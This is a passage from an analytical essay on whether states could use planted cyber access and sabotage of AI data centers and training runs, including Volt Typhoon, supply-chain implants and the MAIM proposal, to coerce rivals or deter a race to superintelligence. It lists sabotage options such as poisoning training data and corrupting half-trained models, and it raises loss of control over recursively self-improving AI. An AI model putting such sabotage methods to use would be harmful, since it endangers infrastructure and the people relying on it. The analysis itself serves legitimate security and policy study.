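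Help Net Security cites research that found the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a model stays nearly constant however large the training set is. This makes sabotage through training data more plausible, but an intruder would need access to that data, which a foothold in a power or water company doesn't provide.

An attacker would also struggle to tell whether the sabotage was working. Engineers constantly monitor a training run's measurements and already expect some chips to fail. Small errors might have no lasting effect, and engineers would notice large ones and restart the run from a checkpoint. Silent degradation could therefore delay a company by months or not at all. It also works poorly as a threat, because a victim who hears about it will start looking for the cause.

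### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 provide the best measure of what physical damage does. Amazon reported at the time that the sites had structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (Arab News, 2026) reports that on September 15, about 28 weeks into the outage, the company announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the United Arab Emirates. It was still replacing equipment and gave no date for restoring service, but promised an update "in the coming months".

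Amazon also could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in the worst-hit of its three UAE zones. A zone is a group of data centers meant to fail independently of other zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what Amazon had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. Herzinger explains in *Gathering Clouds* (2026) that the design allowed for the loss of one zone, but the strikes took out several at once.

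Most customers were running again long before September. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Amazon as saying these customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Herzinger takes this as evidence for spreading computing widely, though he acknowledges an interest because he works for Microsoft, which sells such services. The evidence is good for websites and business software but weaker for AI training, because a few hundred servers are much easier to find in another country than half a gigawatt of chips in one place.

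Twenty-eight weeks is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result for sabotage through a network, because a cyberattack can't bring down a roof and the war probably slowed the repairs. An attacker who destroyed a site's transformers or cooling plant might still cause a disruption nearly that long.

### Components from Chinese suppliers

An attacker might not have to break into a data center if its equipment arrived with the access already built in. Harris and Harris make this argument in their 2025 report, warning that a national project to build superintelligence would risk installing Chinese "trojan horses" along with its power and cooling equipment. For the report, they interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces operators.

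American technology firms depend on Chinese suppliers. The American Security Project names Chinese companies that supply them with circuit boards, optical links and, more recently, liquid cooling parts. Chinese parts create an opportunity for sabotage, but the Gladstone report offers much less evidence that anyone has taken it. The report asserts that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese components that could serve as back doors. It also says that back-door electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers, but supports this with a link to a story from the broadcaster CBN. It doesn't identify a device or describe a test that others could repeat.

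Baseboard management controllers are a similar case. According to Harris and Harris, one company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the world's supply. If that is right, a compromise of ASPEED could affect a large number of AI servers. Harris and Harris argue that China should be expected to target ASPEED, which is Taiwanese. That is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that China has succeeded.

In a report covered by Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a data center's security chief estimated that recovery from a physical attack on a key component would take a year, or "Six months at least". The attack would cost about $20,000. Because it was a physical strike, the estimate is weak evidence of what a planted part could do. Perrigo adds that the report's authors had learned of a real attack on one component that would have shut a site for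 months if it had worked, but they named neither the site nor the component. An outside expert in the same article agreed that AI companies were vulnerable to Chinese intelligence, but his example was the theft of company secrets.

The public version of the report redacts many technical details, possibly for good reasons, and officials who read the full text may know more. On the public evidence, hardware access in American AI data centers is a plausible danger that nobody has demonstrated. If it exists, it would be harder to remove than Volt Typhoon's stolen passwords, because changing passwords would leave it in place. The attacker would still need a way to trigger it at the right moment.

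China could also gain leverage as a supplier without planting anything. Harris and Harris expect that if the race for superintelligence became close, deliveries of Chinese generators and transformers would slow down, and nobody could quite prove that Beijing was responsible. The delays would lengthen every repair that needed those parts, including repairs after a Chinese attack. Slowing deliveries seems a more dependable source of leverage than a hidden circuit, because an inspection could find the circuit.

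### American and Chinese exposure

Clancy and Naugle's model, which builds up from the server cabinet to the nation's total computing power, is useful for comparing the two countries. In the model, a country with plenty of chips can keep growing until it runs short of something else, such as electricity, and then more chips don't help. So an attacker would do the most harm by targeting whatever the rival is already short of, which differs between the two countries.

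The American Security Project calls power the main constraint on building data centers in the United States and estimates that about 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. A destroyed substation would therefore be very hard to make up for, especially if the replacement parts came from China. Chinese operators could probably replace transformers and cooling equipment sooner, because so much of it is made in China, but US export controls would make advanced chips harder for them to replace. Both countries have relied on factories in Taiwan for such chips, so in a war over the island neither could count on replacing the ones it lost.

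The United States also has more large sites to attack. Of the 11 in Clancy and Naugle's data, 10 are American, and the other is an Alibaba site of about 474 MW at Zhangbei, in northern China. The true imbalance may be smaller, because Epoch AI, which supplied the data, relies partly on permits and company announcements, and Chinese sites may be harder to document that way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that cooling equipment is visible to satellites, which limits how well either country can hide its sites. Having many sites also gives American companies more places to move their work, if they can free up the chips.

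On balance, the United States looks more exposed to a long loss of power, and China to a long loss of chips. This comparison considers only what would be hard to replace. Almost all public evidence of planted access concerns Chinese footholds in American networks, and it is not publicly known how much access the United States has to the utilities that serve Zhangbei.

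## How hidden access becomes a threat

A state that could black out a rival's data centers gains no influence until the rival knows it can. But the evidence needed to convince the rival is usually enough for the rival to remove the access. Suppose Chinese officials told Washington that they could switch off the substation serving OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. American officials would want proof. If the Chinese named the account they meant to use, the utility could disable it the same afternoon. If they gave no details, the Americans might reasonably take the threat for a bluff.

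### Missiles and passwords

A state can reveal its nuclear weapons without making them much less useful. The Soviet Union drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let satellites photograph its missile and submarine bases. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains that the Soviet Union lost little by this, because nobody could count on intercepting every missile, and knowing how many there were made a rival hardly any safer. Most other military capabilities become less effective when an enemy learns about them, and cyber operations lose the most because they depend on deception. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of discovering it.

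Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a hidden capability is hard to use as a threat because the target cannot credibly promise not to counter it once it is revealed. Before Pearl Harbor, Japan could not show the United States what it could do to the Pacific Fleet, because the United States could not credibly promise to leave the ships where they were. Similarly, no government would promise to leave a foothold in its grid alone. They conclude that cyber operations are generally far better suited to "winning than warning", which would make planted access more useful for fighting a war than for preventing one.

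Their main subject, though, is the hacking of nuclear command systems, which a government would repair quickly. Power and water companies are slower. A software maker can close a flaw everywhere with one patch, but when an intruder has copied passwords, each company has to work out which accounts are compromised and change their passwords. Volt Typhoon was still attacking US utilities in 2025, two years after the first public warning. Revealing this kind of access risks losing it, but the risk is probably smaller than it would have been for Stuxnet.

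### When it pays to reveal access

Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability deliberately when they could duplicate it and when the adversary may not manage to counter it. Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), gives examples of both choices. In the 1960s the United States kept quiet about how well it could track Soviet missile submarines, fearing that the Soviets would find countermeasures. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air defense communications to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive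 overhaul.

By these standards, China could reveal some of its access without losing much, but that access is also the least frightening. A stolen password for a small utility's office network is easy to replace, and small utilities respond slowly. A working route into the controls of one particular substation is much harder to replace, and the owner could close it as soon as somebody pointed it out.

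A crisis can make a state more willing to reveal its access, because a state that expects to use that access within days has less to lose by showing it. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identifies three reasons a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis: to substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

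In *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (2013), written for the Pentagon, RAND researcher Martin Libicki uses "brandishing" to mean displaying a cyber capability to influence a rival. Harris (2013) quotes the report's main points in *Hacking for Changing*. A state that brandishes a capability wants to declare that it has one, suggest that it might use it in particular circumstances, and indicate that this would really hurt. The most obvious method is to break into a system and leave a calling card that the target's leaders will hear about. But Libicki warns that getting into a system is not the same as making it fail. A calling card in a utility's billing server, for example, would prove only that an intruder had entered the office network, not that the intruder could open a breaker.

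Libicki thinks brandishing can reinforce a deterrent that is already fairly strong, but is unlikely to make up for the lack of something like the will to go to war. Brandishing may sometimes work without any access. According to Al Jundi's summary of *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a state can undermine a rival's trust in its data just by suggesting that somebody has corrupted it. An AI company that heard this on the 60th day of a training run might spend days checking its data and checkpoints, even if the claim were false. Repeated claims would presumably be less effective each time.

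In a later article, *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (2018), Libicki adds that the uncertain effects of a cyberattack weaken it as a threat. The harm depends roughly on how long the victim takes to recover, which neither side may know in advance. A certain 10-day outage and a 10 percent chance of a 100-day outage carry the same expected loss, but leaders tempted by aggression tend to be optimists, and an optimist can assume the less certain attack will fail. Libicki also notes that if a state keeps talking about its cyber options, its rival may conclude that the state no longer intends to use anything stronger.

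Erica Borghard (now Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan examined cyber operations as tools of coercion in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), and she returned to the subject with Michael Poznansky in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (2023). Any coercer, they write, needs the ability and the will to carry out its threat, and the threatened harm has to outweigh what the target would gain by refusing. Like Schelling, they add that the target must know what the coercer wants and believe that complying will spare it. Reassurance is especially hard with planted access, since the target has to assume that the footholds will remain after it gives in.

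Lonergan and Poznansky do not think cyber threats are uniquely weak. Sanctions and bombing also often fail to coerce, and leaders use them because they lack better options. In the rare cases where cyber coercion could work, they expect it to be combined with other kinds of pressure. They also think China might try it despite poor odds, because it has few other ways to target the American homeland directly.

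### Ways around the problem

The least risky way for a state to convey a threat without giving up its access is to hint at it in private. A hint gives defenders no particular account or substation to search for, and it lets the target back down without public humiliation. But a state with no access could drop the same hint. Gartzke and Lindsay make this objection to vague threats in general, though they allow that a weak state can sometimes gain by passing for a strong one. A private hint is therefore most likely to persuade a government that already has its own evidence of the access.

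The coercer can supply some evidence of its access by letting the target find one foothold and infer that there are others. If investigators have found 10 footholds and believe they find about one in five, they should expect about 40 more. But they can't be sure of that rate. If they find half, only 10 remain, and if they find one in fifty, 490 do. This uncertainty helps the coercer when the target fears the worst.

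Defenders also learn from each discovery what to look for, so a coercer would want to sacrifice a foothold that had little in common with the rest. Green and Long describe a successful deception of this kind from the 1980s, when the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked but fed it false information about how they worked. As of 1988, the CIA had seen no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Such a deception would be harder inside a utility, because its investigators can examine their own computers, whereas the Soviets had no stealth aircraft to take apart.

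A reputation for regaining access helps an attacker because the threat then rests on its skill rather than on any particular foothold. Volt Typhoon earned such a reputation by continuing to operate after the KV takedown. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a reputation for skill may strengthen general deterrence, the caution a capable adversary inspires even outside a crisis. They suspect that the United States gained some of this deterrence from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks, though it wanted neither disclosure.

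This reputation is less useful for threatening sabotage on a particular day, because the operators might need months to regain access to the controls of a pumping station. US officials might believe the operators would eventually get back in but doubt they could do anything this week.

A coercer with enough footholds can lose most of them and still keep its leverage. Suppose each foothold has a chance *s* of surviving the search that a threat sets off. The chance that at least one of *n* footholds survives is then 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *s* is 10 percent, a single foothold would probably be lost, but a state with 20 would have an 88 percent chance of keeping at least one. This calculation overstates the coercer's chances because it assumes that the searches succeed or fail independently. If all 20 footholds depended on the same flaw in the same firewall, one patch might close them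 all.

The footholds that survive may also be in the wrong places. On average, only two of the 20 would remain. Two might be enough to carry out a threat to black out some American towns, but probably not a threat against one particular AI data center, unless most of the 20 led to that site. A large stock of footholds therefore supports deterrence by punishment better than deterrence by denial.

An attacker might safely reveal some kinds of access because the owner could not remove them in time. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* gives the example of an implant in hard-to-reach hardware that the attacker can activate wirelessly. A state could reveal such an implant and demand concessions before the victim removed it. A planted part in a transformer that takes a long time to replace would make a better threat than any password. So far, there is only thin public evidence that anyone has planted such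 parts in equipment for American data centers.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays for the key, also avoids the dilemma of having to prove a capability while keeping it hidden. The attackers have already done the harm and can offer to undo it. *The Political Economy of Ransomware* (Jun, 2021) presents ransomware as a counterexample to the view that coercion is inherently difficult in cyberspace. Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, paid its attackers almost $5 million in May 2021.

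Payments like this are weak evidence that a government would give up something important. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that ransom demands work when paying costs less than investigating the attack or reinstalling the system. Abandoning Taiwan or a leading AI project would be a far greater loss than any of those expenses. An AI company with offline copies of its checkpoints would also have less reason to pay. And a state that locked up a data center's files would have begun an attack, so it would face the risks of retaliation that it had postponed by only planting access.

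### The Geneva meeting

The closest thing to a known Chinese threat based on Volt Typhoon's access is a private hint made in December 2024, when senior American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for half a day of talks about cyber tensions. According to SOFX's *China Hints at Role in US Cyberattacks During Secret Meeting* (2025), Nate Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, led the American delegation, which included people from the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Foreign Ministry, led the Chinese side.

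The Wall Street Journal broke the story in April 2025, citing unnamed people familiar with the meeting, and the other press accounts derive from its report. According to Taiwan News's summary of that report, Wang indicated that the intrusions into American infrastructure resulted from US military backing for Taiwan, but the Chinese officials did not say that Beijing was responsible. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the Journal's description of the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". A former American official said that most of the delegation took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

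Other outlets dropped much of this ambiguity when they retold the story. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* said that Chinese officials had "confirmed" conducting the attacks, though it also reported that the remarks had been described as ambiguous. The evidence is still only the recollections of a few Americans about what a Chinese diplomat meant.

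Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reports that the remarks startled these Americans because they were used to hearing Chinese officials blame the campaign on criminals or accuse the United States of having an overactive imagination. This break from the usual denials is better evidence of a deliberate message than the same words would be from someone who had never discussed the subject. Still, a foreign ministry official might bring up Taiwan in almost any conversation about bad relations with the United States, and Wang may have meant only that American policy was making everything worse.

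If Wang's remarks were a warning, they did not meet all of Lonergan and Poznansky's requirements for coercion. They concerned Taiwan, but the published accounts include no particular act that the United States should avoid, no harm that would follow, and no assurance that the intruders would leave if Washington complied. The remarks were good enough as a message meant to make American leaders generally more cautious about a war over Taiwan. China also lost no access by making them, since Wang disclosed no foothold.

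The timing makes a deliberate warning a little more plausible. Donald Trump had won the presidential election the month before, and both the Biden White House and Trump's transition team received briefings on the meeting. Dakota Cary, a China researcher at the security company SentinelOne, thought Beijing may have wanted to show the incoming administration more directly what was at stake in a conflict over Taiwan.

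China continued its public denials after Geneva. In August 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) quoted Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian as saying that American accusations about QTFY, the other Chinese group, lacked evidence. Lin also accused the United States of preparing attacks on Chinese infrastructure. Like the earlier denials, these statements reveal little about what Wang meant.

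The remarks were more likely a deliberate hint than a misunderstanding, mainly because they surprised experienced American officials. But one ambiguous conversation is weak evidence that China has a settled policy of coercion through planted access.

### Whether Washington did the signaling

Wang could be vague because the US government had already found the intrusions, attributed them to China and said so publicly. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) suggests that historians will see May 2023, when CISA warned about Volt Typhoon, as the moment the US government sounded the alarm about the Chinese cyber threat.

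American officials have since delivered most of the message that Libicki says a state wants to send when it brandishes its access, including when China might use that access and how much harm that would do. Americans are also more likely to believe this from their own agencies than from Beijing, so if China wanted the United States to fear for its utilities, it did not have to prove anything itself.

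China probably did not plan the exposure. Both before and after it, the operators tried much harder to hide than a group that wanted to be found would have. China also lost the KV botnet and whatever access the victims closed once they knew the group's methods. The most likely explanation is that China wanted to keep the access secret and later got some use out of the publicity, possibly in Geneva.

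US officials could hardly have kept quiet about the intrusions, because private companies own much of the infrastructure and can't remove intruders they have never heard of. Officials have issued warnings that tell companies how to find stolen accounts, which weakens the intruders' access. They have also given speeches about imminent blackouts, which mostly spread fear.

### How often cyber operations win concessions

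In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) classified 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. They counted each campaign as one operation, even if it involved thousands of intrusions. Espionage, which seeks information, made up 54 percent. Another 33 percent were disruption, which is harassment that takes little effort, such as defacing a website or flooding it with traffic. The remaining 13 percent were degradation, which takes more effort and aims to damage or destroy part of the target's networks or their functions.

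Only 11 operations, or 4 percent, appeared to produce even a temporary political concession. All 11 took place alongside other pressure, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats, so it is hard to say how much the hacking contributed. Most were long American counterespionage efforts, usually aimed at China or Russia.

A later version of the dataset extends to 2020 and contains 433 incidents. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, its creators' announcement, reports that the share with concessions fell from 4.5 percent of 266 incidents in the earlier version to 2.8 percent. (Its total for the earlier version differs slightly from the 2019 paper's.) Both percentages work out to about 12 concessions, so the 167 additional incidents seem to have included hardly any. But the team also rebuilt the data, so the 12 may not all be the same cases.

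More than half of the operations were espionage, which usually involves no demand, so these figures don't measure the success rate of cyber threats. Even on the generous assumption that all 11 concessions in the 2019 paper came from the 124 operations that were not espionage, the rate for those operations is about 9 percent. That is still well below the roughly 35 percent that Downes found for compellence in general, but Downes studied attempts to coerce, and many of the 124 operations may have been harassment or retaliation.

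The kind of operation may also matter. In *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, 2018), a talk on a book about the same research, Valeriano described cyber operations as covert coercion that typically sends ambiguous signals or demonstrates resolve. According to a passage from the book in Comment Central's *Cyber Strategy*, only the costlier and more complex degradation attacks tend to produce concessions. Sabotage of a major power supply or AI data center would belong in that category, but attacks at that level have very few precedents. On the dataset's ten-point severity scale, where ten means mass deaths, no incident through 2020 scored above six.

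The data also show little about threats that nobody carried out, although latent leverage works through such threats. Suppose a president decides against sending a carrier to the Taiwan Strait partly because an adviser mentions Volt Typhoon. The threat has worked, but no attack takes place and the adviser's remark stays classified, so a researcher collecting public reports of cyber incidents has nothing to record. If effective threats often go unused, a dataset of operations will overrepresent failures. But a president might also send the carrier without considering Volt Typhoon at all, and researchers would miss that failure too.

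The record may also become a poorer guide as AI improves. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on the strategic results of cyber operations, and that AI will ease that shortage. More capable attackers could cause larger and better-timed disruptions, which would remove one reason to doubt their threats. But they would still have to prove their capability without losing their access in the process.

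The numbers are good evidence that small cyberattacks seldom win concessions by themselves, but much weaker evidence about what a government would do if it believed a rival could shut down its ports for a month.

### US policy on Taiwan

If planted access had already influenced the United States, the effect would probably appear in US policy on Taiwan. None of the accounts of the Geneva meeting describes a later American concession, although the briefings had reached people who could have made one. The easiest responses to trace, such as public warnings and court-ordered seizures, concern the networks themselves.

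Taiwan News reported in April 2025 that the Trump administration planned to dismiss cybersecurity workers and had just fired the head of the National Security Agency. Neither decision is a good measure of how seriously anyone took China's hackers, even though an administration badly frightened by Volt Typhoon would more likely have been hiring. The job cuts were sweeping, and the firing was part of a purge of officials whom Trump's circle considered disloyal.

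Even a clear softening of US policy on Taiwan would be hard to attribute to planted access. In May 2026, Xi Jinping told Trump that any misstep over the island could push their countries toward direct confrontation (Noury, 2026, *China fires verbal warning shot at US over Taiwan*). A president who became more cautious after hearing this might be thinking of missiles, trade or nuclear war much more than blackouts at home. Connecting a policy change to planted access would require more specific evidence, such as testimony that an official had delayed an arms sale because of the risk to American utilities. The published accounts of Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting contain no such evidence. The United States has also not yet had to decide whether to fight for Taiwan, which is the decision China would most want to influence.

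## Whether planted access would deter a race to superintelligence

The most ambitious proposed use of this kind of sabotage is to keep a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project before it nears completion. They think this is roughly the situation already, and that governments should work to keep it that way.

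Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival would have a motive for sabotage whether the project was going well or badly. Success might give the project's owner a "strategic monopoly" on power, for example by letting it find every submarine and mobile launcher that the rival's nuclear deterrent depends on. The owner might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. They worry most about an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

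They cite as a precedent that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The case shows that leaders do consider preventive sabotage when a rival is about to become much more powerful, but that they can also decide to accept the rival's gain.

### From espionage to missile strikes

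Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage against an AI company's offices, phones and workplace messages. The next step is covert sabotage, such as stealing the model, making its chips fail more often, or degrading a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The ladder then rises to open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, followed by physical strikes on the same places. At the top, a state attacks many data centers at once or threatens things unrelated to AI.

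They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and they advise states to prepare more cyberattacks on AI projects to avoid resorting to such strikes. The attacks they suggest include poisoning training data, corrupting a half-trained model, interfering with the software that works around faulty chips, and undermining cooling or power. Training runs are unpredictable even without an attack, so engineers might blame the damage on bad luck.

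That last advantage is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, because Hendrycks and colleagues also say that deterrence holds only if each side's readiness to sabotage the other is common knowledge. If an attack passes for bad luck, it may delay a project, but the people running the project learn nothing from it about the risks of racing.

### Access that has to be ready beforehand

A state could not build up this access once the race had reached its last stage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, estimates that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. An intruder who starts from a utility's office network can need that long just to learn which command opens which breaker. So the state would have to plant its access in the right data centers, or in the companies that supply them, before anybody knew it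 would be needed.

Hendrycks and colleagues say little about how to keep such access. In a table of AI problems, they class preparing cyberattacks on data centers as "tame", meaning that the job has clear boundaries and an obvious test of success. They class signaling intent and watching a rival's projects as "wicked", meaning that these problems never stay solved. Writing the attack may well be tame, but keeping it usable seems at least as wicked as the surveillance, because defenders keep changing passwords, replacing equipment and looking for intruders.

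The key factor here is persistence, the chance that unused access survives a given period. A foothold with an 80 percent chance of surviving each year has only a 51 percent chance of lasting three. Volt Typhoon kept its access to some networks for at least five years, but those victims included utilities with old equipment and small security teams. Big AI sites change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site in Indiana grew by more than a third during 2026. An intruder with access to the controls of the first buildings might have no way into those of the new ones.

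Hendrycks and Khoja write that cyber commands need little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centers, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is their job even when little is at stake. They don't give an example involving an AI data center, but Volt Typhoon and Stuxnet make the claim plausible. If it is true, though, planted access is a weaker signal of a rival's resolve. American officials who found Chinese access at an AI site could not infer that Beijing was determined to stop superintelligence, since China might have planted the access anyway.

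### How sure of failure a government would have to be

Suppose a government is deciding whether to race for superintelligence. Not racing is worth 0 to it, success is worth *G*, and an attempt that ends in sabotage is worth −*C*. If it puts the chance of successful sabotage at *p*, its expected payoff from racing is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*. The government races if this is positive, which is when *p* is less than *G*/(*G* + *C*).

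If the gain from success is ten times the loss from a failed attempt, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. It would be 50 percent if the gain and loss were equal, and 99 percent if the gain were a hundred times the loss. MAIM's own premises raise the threshold, because a strategic monopoly on power would be worth an enormous amount to whoever got it.

Deterrence depends on the racing government's own estimate of *p*, and hidden access is a poor way to raise that estimate. For sabotage to succeed, a foothold must survive until the critical moment and reach equipment that the project cannot do without. The rival's leaders must then order the attack, and it must work, probably without a full rehearsal, and do lasting damage. If each of these five conditions had a 90 percent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of meeting all five would be 59 percent.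 To raise that to 91 percent, each condition would need a chance of about 98 percent.

A government that knew of no footholds in its AI data centers would have no obvious reason to estimate *p* that high. Its rival could reveal some footholds to raise the estimate, but the government would then remove them, and *p* might end up lower than before. Having many footholds would not help the rival much either, because few of them would lead to the project's own site.

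Advocates of MAIM can fairly answer that they never meant cyberattacks to be enough on their own. Suppose planted access has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project, and missiles would stop it in 80 percent of the remaining cases. The combined chance is 92 percent, just over the threshold. But if the racing government sees only a 50 percent chance that its rival would fire missiles at a country with nuclear weapons, the total drops to 76 percent and the government races. So the credibility of MAIM may depend mostly on missiles, which nobody has to hide, and on whether anyone would dare to use them.

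If the government believes that its rival would carry on and win, stopping is worth less than 0, say −*D*, and the threshold rises to (*G* + *D*)/(*G* + *C*). Once *D* is as large as *C*, the threshold is 100 percent and no threat of sabotage is enough. China therefore could not expect to deter an American project while visibly racing ahead with its own. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own, which would keep *D* small.

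Fear of losing control, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If, in units of *C*, a superintelligence under control is worth 10 and losing control of it is worth −30, then a 20 percent chance of losing control reduces *G* to 2 and the threshold to 67 percent. At a 25 percent chance, *G* is 0 and the government has nothing to gain by racing, even without a threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues regard loss of control as the likely result of a full-speed recursion, and a government that agreed with them would hardly need deterring. The threat of sabotage has to deter the governments that disagree, which would also give *G* the highest values.

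### Red lines that are hard to see

*Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies standard deterrence theory to the proposal. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, but the essay gives only Abecassis's own views. He lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing a red line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. Its capability and its will to carry out the threat must both be credible. The threatened loss must exceed what the other side could gain, and the other side must be influenced by losses and gains.

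Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest failing is in its red lines. Hendrycks's usual example is fully automated AI research, but a government that waited for it would be reacting at the last possible moment. A company can also approach it gradually, handing a little more of the research to AI each month, so that no single step looks like a reason to attack. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because AI systems tend to improve at many things together, and even developers, who know more than a foreign spy service would, can't predict very well how capable their next model will be.

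Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would be slow enough to notice and that deterrence doesn't require precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the US grid. This ambiguous threat is weak evidence that ambiguity would work for MAIM, because nobody doubts that the United States has nuclear weapons, and a blackout is easy to observe. A state threatening sabotage to deter superintelligence would be relying on an uncertain weapon, and it might not be able to see the event that was supposed to trigger its use.

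The same example can also be used to argue against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* cites the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If vague nuclear threats deter attacks on the grid, they may also deter attacks on the data centers connected to it.

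Hendrycks and Khoja summarize a related objection from Jason Ross Arnold, that governments can't observe each other's AI projects well and could be caught off guard by a sudden jump in capability. They accept the objection but say it applies to any race to superintelligence, not just to MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't help governments observe their rivals' projects. But Arnold's point still counts against MAIM as a deterrent, because a state can hardly punish a step it doesn't know its rival has taken.

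Planted access could help with this problem, since footholds for sabotage can also be used for spying. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security at AI companies would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to spy and do damage. The places a state would want to watch also differ from those it would want to sabotage. The best evidence of a recursion would be in a company's internal messages and computing logs, and a foothold in a substation gives access to neither.

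Inspections would give a better view, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the threat isn't convincing until inspections have made the red line visible. He thinks a state could avoid the circularity by threatening something unconnected with dangerous AI until the rival lets inspectors in, but he calls this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

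### Sabotage that only delays

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could stop an AI project for good. Engineers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier version of the model. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises he knows of, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and the results of such exercises depend heavily on what the designers assume about the effects of an attack.

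If sabotage only delays a project, the government can try again, so each act of sabotage has to be more reliable. If a government could make three attempts, sabotage would have to work about 97 percent of the time on each one to give a 91 percent chance of stopping all three.

But a delay may be all that a rival needs. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argued that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, rather than from how good the rival's AI is. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. If so, six months of disruption could erase the American lead. By the earlier outage arithmetic, an attacker who could only switch off the power would need around 240 successful blackouts to cause that much delay, while one attack that destroyed hard-to-replace transformers might be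 enough. Most of the access that investigators have attributed to Volt Typhoon could only switch off the power, so it would be a poor instrument for MAIM even if it led to the right buildings. During a recursion, a six-month gap could also matter far more than it did in 2025, so a short delay at the right moment might help the rival a great deal.

The objection that may be hardest to answer comes from three researchers at RAND. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state halting its own project loses essentially what it would lose to sabotage, the project itself. In the terms used above, *C* is close to 0 and the threshold is close to 100 percent, so a government in that position might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

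This objection is somewhat overstated, because *C* is not really 0. A government that stops early saves the money it would have spent later, keeps its equipment and avoids a confrontation. It also keeps its ordinary AI services, which a rival might damage along with the dangerous project. But these benefits are small compared with world dominance, so the objection holds unless the rival threatens something bigger.

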